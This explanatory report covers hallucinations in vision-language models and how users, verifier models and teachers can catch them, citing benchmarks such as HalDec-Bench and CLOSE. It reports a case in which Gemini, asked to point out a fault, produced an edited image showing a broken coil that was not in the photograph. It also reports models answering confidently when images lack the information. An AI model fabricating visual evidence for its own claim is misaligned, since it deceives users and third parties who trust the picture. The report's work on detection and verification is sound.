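Some models can now edit images as well as read them, so a marked image can mislead users by showing something that wasn't in the original. TechRadar's *‘I don't understand how this happens’* describes a Reddit user who was trying to repair a clothes dryer. The user photographed the inside of the machine, and Google's Gemini said that the heating element was broken. The user couldn't see a break and asked Gemini to point to it with an arrow. Gemini returned a picture with an arrow pointing to a broken coil, but the break wasn't in the original photograph.

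Asking for the arrow was a sensible check, and it would have worked with ordinary annotation software, which draws a mark over the photograph and leaves everything underneath unchanged. The arrow would have pointed at an intact coil and exposed the error. An image generator instead produces a whole new picture that fits both the photograph and the request. Because the request was for an arrow pointing to a break, a picture that fits it shows a break even though the coil was intact.

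The new picture added no evidence, because Gemini's original claim had shaped the question, which then shaped the picture. The picture would still have looked like strong evidence to anyone who saw it without the original, such as a friend asked for a second opinion or a shop selling replacement parts.

This is one person's account on a discussion site, so it doesn't show how often such edits happen. The user noticed because they had already looked for the break and could compare the result with both the photograph and the dryer. If a blind user asked for the same arrow and forwarded the result to a sighted relative, the relative might honestly confirm a fault that the dryer didn't have.

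### What users can do now

The most dependable check uses evidence that didn't come from the model. A teacher can look at the drawing, and the woman with the medicine can phone the pharmacist. In Hong and Kacorri's grocery experiment, touch and memory helped people catch nearly half of the wrong answers. Users can ask before each check whether its result would be different if the claim were false.

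Teachers can look at the drawing and note its main contents before they read the feedback, much as FeedbackWriter's assistants first judged the essays for themselves. No experiment has measured how many errors this catches, but it is one of the few ways to notice something the feedback never mentions. If there isn't time, the best comments to check are requests to add something, because feedback so often wrongly describes things as missing.

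Having the model list what it sees before it comments also helps. This made errors less common in Bewersdorff and colleagues' study, and users can check the list against the drawing faster than they can check several paragraphs.

Questions should not assume the answer. "How many arrows are there, and which way does each one point?" is safer than "What is missing from this drawing?" After the dryer case, TechRadar similarly recommended open-ended questions over requests to point out what is wrong. There is less evidence for this advice, mainly that case and examples such as Gemini's two opinions of the same outfit.

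To check a detail that matters, users can ask about it again in a new conversation, so that the earlier answer isn't part of the model's input, and then ask a model from another company. The question should cover only that detail, because most of Chen, Iyer and Pavel's participants found nine full descriptions too much to process. If the answers contradict each other, none is safe to act on without another check, including when most of them agree. Even if all the answers agree, they may share the same mistake.

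Retaking a poor photograph is worthwhile before asking the model anything else, because the models that Garg and colleagues tested did much worse on poor photographs than on clear ones. Blind users can turn the object, move the phone or change the light, then check whether the answer changes.

A sighted user can ask the model to describe where the evidence is, such as "the third coil from the left", and then look for it in the original photograph. If the model sends back a marked picture instead, the user should compare it with the original, because changes in texture, lettering or background suggest that the software has redrawn the photograph. A blind user who wants a sighted person's opinion should send them the photograph from the phone's camera roll, without the model's version or answer.

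## Whether software can do the checking

A teacher would not be able to look at every drawing, repeat the important questions and compare the answers in time to return the work. Software could do some of this checking with a verifier, a model that checks another model's claims against the image. How much it can do depends on how many errors it finds and whether it misreads the same drawings as the model that wrote the feedback.

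### How a verifier works

Suppose the feedback on the water-cycle drawing is "Your blue arrows stand out well. Add arrows to show water rising from the sea." A typical verifier works in four steps:

1. The software splits the feedback into single claims. The first sentence claims that the drawing has arrows and that they are blue. The second implies that no arrows rise from the sea.
2. It turns each claim into a question about the image, such as "What colour are the arrows?" and "Do any arrows rise from the sea?"
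3. A second model answers each question from the drawing, ideally without receiving the feedback.
4. The software compares the answers with the claims. If the second model finds arrows rising from the sea, the request for them fails, and the software flags or removes it.

*DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites FaithScore as an earlier tool that checks an answer fact by fact, and POPE as a simpler test with questions only about whether particular objects are present.

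The software can miss false absences at the first step. If it treats "Add arrows" as advice, it never checks whether the arrows are already there. He and colleagues' Visual Fidelity score has the same gap. A verifier also starts from the feedback, so it can't detect that the feedback never mentions the sun.

*CLOSE* (2026) describes a version that checks only objects. For each object in a caption, the software gives the model that wrote the caption only the image and asks "Is there a X in this image?" This self-check can work because models are better at judging claims than at producing them, probably because the short question leaves out the rest of the caption, which might make a familiar object seem probable.

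The software rejects an object if the model's confidence is below a cut-off, which has to suit the model. Rejecting 35% of mentions required a cut-off of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B but 0.9999 for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. If a developer changed the model and kept the old cut-off, the software would reject a very different share of mentions.

### Models seldom check unless told to

A separate check might be unnecessary if a capable model already notices conflicts between text and image. *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten models. GPT-4o was used to plant flaws in visual maths questions, and people then reviewed the questions. One, for example, said there were four rings when the picture showed eight. The test covered seven types of flaw, with 300 questions for each. Each model received every question twice, once on its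 own and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors.

| Model | Flaws reported without the instruction | Flaws reported with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.71% | 55.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.43% | 39.10% |
| Grok 3 | 15.14% | 58.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.95% | 57.72% |

The other six models reported fewer than 6% of the flaws without the instruction. GPT-4o could find more than half of them, but rarely did so unprompted.

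These flaws were in the user's question, not in a model's own output, and some, such as a wrong formula, had nothing to do with the image. Every question contained a flaw, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. A model had to identify the planted flaw to get credit, which it could seldom do by guessing, but the same instruction might also have made it object to sound questions, like reviewer B. The models are now old, but the gap is large enough that developers should build in an explicit check rather than rely on a model to check unprompted.

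### How many errors a verifier finds

Saito and colleagues built HalDec-Bench to measure how well models detect errors in captions. They had ten models write detailed descriptions of images from two public collections, and added pictures that five image generators had made from text. After a trial on 100 images, they kept only the annotators who met their standard. They gave trusted annotators' votes more weight, and checked a sentence themselves if one trusted annotator or any two annotators marked it incorrect. In *AlignBench*, an earlier version of the collection, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) had five workers label each sentence independently.

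Each verifier received one sentence at a time with the image and rated how well the two matched on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers calculated the AUC from these scores, given here as a percentage, where 50 is chance. Averaged over captions from eight models, Gemini 3 Pro reached 79.8, GPT-5 77.9 and GPT-4o 65.9. The best open model, Llama 4, reached 72.1.

| Model that wrote the captions | Gemini 3 Pro as verifier | GPT-5 as verifier |
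|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 85.2 | 85.4 |
| Llama 4 | 83.0 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 80.7 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5 | 75.8 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.2 | 60.4 |

Verifiers did worse on captions from better models, which make fewer errors but tend to make subtle ones. None of the 21 verifiers scored above 62.2 on Gemini 3 Pro's captions.

Wrong labels may explain part of this, because a verifier that correctly disagreed with one would have been scored as wrong. When the researchers rechecked 539 sentences, 97% of the labels were right. Mislabeling 3% of sentences matters little for ShareGPT, where about a quarter of sentences contain errors, but it matters a lot for GPT-5, where only 6.5% do.

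The verifiers were weakest on errors of direction and number. In feedback on the water cycle, these would be comments such as "Your arrows point down" or "You have drawn two arrows". The verifiers also gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether true or false, although they were not told a sentence's position. Opening sentences tend to give an overview, and models may score these higher because they are common in the training data.

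Finding the wrong words within a sentence was harder still. Even when told that a sentence contained an error, the best of the four models tested located only 24.2% of the false segments. A teacher might therefore see a long sentence flagged without learning which part to doubt.

The benchmark has no separate category for false claims that something is absent, presumably because captions seldom say what is missing. Its results therefore provide little evidence about the most common error in Bewersdorff and colleagues' feedback on drawings.

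### Newer models and real errors

Wang and colleagues gave newer models a harder task. Gemini 3 Pro wrote captions averaging more than 200 words for 1,000 images, including film frames, posters, charts and screenshots. Human annotators corrected the mistakes. The verifiers then had to copy out each original caption and mark the exact words that were wrong.

The researchers also made a second set by planting errors in the corrected captions. One model wrote the errors, and a second model checked the captions for them without the image. The researchers discarded any errors the second model found, because a reader could detect those from the text alone.

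| Verifier | Real errors: false words marked | Real errors: marks that were right | Planted errors: false words marked | Planted errors: marks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 16% | 66% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 16% | 15% | 70% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 7% | 61% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 9% | 7% | 22% |

Marking exact words is much stricter than scoring a sentence, so these figures can't be compared with the AUC scores. But the task was the same for real and planted errors, and most models did far better on the planted ones. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a planted error is a small change to an otherwise sound text, while a real one is tied to how the model produced the caption. One caption of a Mac screenshot wrongly placed the Safari icon in the dock, where it normally appears, and most of the verifiers missed the error.

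The difference also matters for experiments on people. Planting errors is the simplest way to measure a hit rate, but if real errors are harder for people to detect too, such experiments will overestimate how many errors reviewers catch.

Misread text was the easiest kind of real error to find, but even the best model at finding it, Gemini 3 Pro, marked only 40% of the false words. Errors about where things were relative to each other were the most common in the set, and most models marked less than 15% of the false words in those claims.

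Neither benchmark appears to have results for models released later in 2026. Those models may be better verifiers, but they may also write captions with errors that are harder to find.

### Errors that the model and the verifier share

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost equally good at checking ShareGPT's captions, but each was six points worse than the other at checking its own captions. Saito and colleagues call this self-preference, and found it in GPT-4o and Llama 4 too. It is good evidence that a model misses some of its own errors for the same reason it made them, and that a model from another company is a better verifier.

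Self-preference doesn't explain all the low scores, since every verifier did poorly on Gemini 3 Pro's captions. It is also unclear whether self-preference extends to related models. GPT-5 scored eight points below Gemini 3 Pro on captions by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, but it also scored nearly five points below on captions by Llama 4, an unrelated model.

Another test suggests why different models might share errors. The researchers paired sentences with random images, so that the image gave little guidance, and measured how probable Llama 4 rated each sentence. It rated the false sentences as more probable than the true ones, which supports the idea that models' errors follow what is usual. A verifier trained on similar text will have learned similar patterns, and may rate the false sentence as just as likely. Llama 4 still caught many errors in older models' captions, so its judgements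 didn't depend on these patterns alone.

Averaging the scores of two verifiers usually helped, so verifiers must make some different mistakes. On GPT-4o's captions, Llama 4 and GPT-5 mini together scored 73.9, 4.2 points better than the stronger of the two alone. On Gemini 3 Pro's captions, the pair gained 1.7 points but still reached only 57.9. For feedback on drawings, nobody seems to have measured how often a verifier accepts another model's false comments.

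### When the system declines to answer

Besides removing a doubtful claim, a model can abstain by declining a question when the image doesn't contain the answer. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested whether models do this, beginning with a questionnaire they had developed with blind and visually impaired people. According to Hildebrandt, 106 people took part, and the researchers then excluded responses from anyone without a visual impairment.

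The answers shaped tests of tasks such as reading packaging and Braille, recognising assistive devices and answering questions about short videos. The researchers gave the tests to 13 models. They deliberately included some images and videos that did not contain enough information for a reliable answer, and the right response was to say so. According to Søgaard, the models often answered anyway and were most confident on the hardest questions.

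These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may decline more often. But that isn't always an improvement, because a model may also decline questions it could have answered.

*CLOSE* shows that refusing more object mentions leaves fewer invented objects in the output. On long captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, refusing 20% of object mentions cut the share of captions with an invented object by 42%, and refusing 50% cut it by 93%. With Qwen3-VL-8B, refusing 35% of mentions reduced the invented objects that the method could reach from 313 to 14.

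The harm from rejecting objects depends on how many of them were really there. If 10 of every 100 mentions are false, a system that rejects 35 must reject at least 25 of the 90 true ones, and the user loses more than a quarter of the correct information.

Abstention can remove even more of the output when the verifier is weak. Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of GPT-4o's sentences that Llama 4 scored highest, and the share with errors fell from 8.2% to 5.0%. That may be worthwhile for someone who is collecting captions to train a model and can discard millions of them. But a blind person would lose four-fifths of the description, and one in 20 of the remaining sentences would still contain an error.

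A refusal does little harm when the user can ask a better source, such as a pharmacist about the medicine label, but more when they can't, as with the tins in the kitchen.

### Dividing the work between software and people

A system can send the claims it flags to a person instead of removing them. In the hypothetical feedback with 100 claims, 10 of them false, a verifier that flags 70% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones would send 7 false and 9 true claims to the teacher. With only 16 claims to compare with the drawings, the teacher can check each one properly. This example assumes that the teacher recognises 90% of the 7 false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of the 9 true ones.

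| | Reviewer A reads everything | Software removes what it flags | Teacher reads only what the software flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a person reads | 100 | 0 | 16 |
| False claims caught (of 10) | 6 | 7 | about 6 |
| True claims lost (of 90) | 9 | 9 | about 1 |

The teacher catches about as many errors as reviewer A while reading about a sixth as much and deleting far fewer valid comments. But the teacher never reviews the 3 false claims that the verifier missed, so even a more careful teacher wouldn't catch them.

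This verifier is also better than any in HalDec-Bench. Its two rates correspond to an AUC of about 90 if its scores for true and false claims follow normal curves of equal width. The next table uses the same assumption to estimate what the measured scores would mean if the verifier still flagged 10% of true claims.

| Verifier | AUC | False claims flagged (of 10) | False claims the teacher catches |
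|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical verifier | 90 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, average over eight models' captions | 79.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro on GPT-5's captions | 75.8 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro on its own captions | 54.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

These are rough conversions from captions to feedback, but they show that the results depend heavily on the verifier. With Gemini 3 Pro checking GPT-5, the teacher would catch fewer errors than reviewer A, who had no software. A higher cut-off would send more false claims to the teacher, along with many more true ones. If the verifier misses most errors, the teacher has to read nearly everything again.

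The calculation assumes that the teacher ignores whatever the software doesn't flag. A teacher might still read the other 84 claims, but less carefully than without the software. No experiment seems to have tested this with a verifier's flags on claims about an image. The closest evidence comes from radiology and from the survey on image labels. In some studies, radiologists missed more cancers when the software had left them unmarked. In the survey, labelling AI-generated images made people more likely to believe false claims that came with unlabelled images. Both suggest that teachers would check unflagged claims less carefully, but neither shows how large the effect would be for written feedback.

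A school could guard against this by having the software also send the teacher a few unflagged claims, chosen at random and mixed in with the others. If 3 of the 84 claims are false, a sample of 10 has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one of them. This would catch few errors in any single stack of drawings, but after many stacks the school would know roughly how many errors its verifier was missing.
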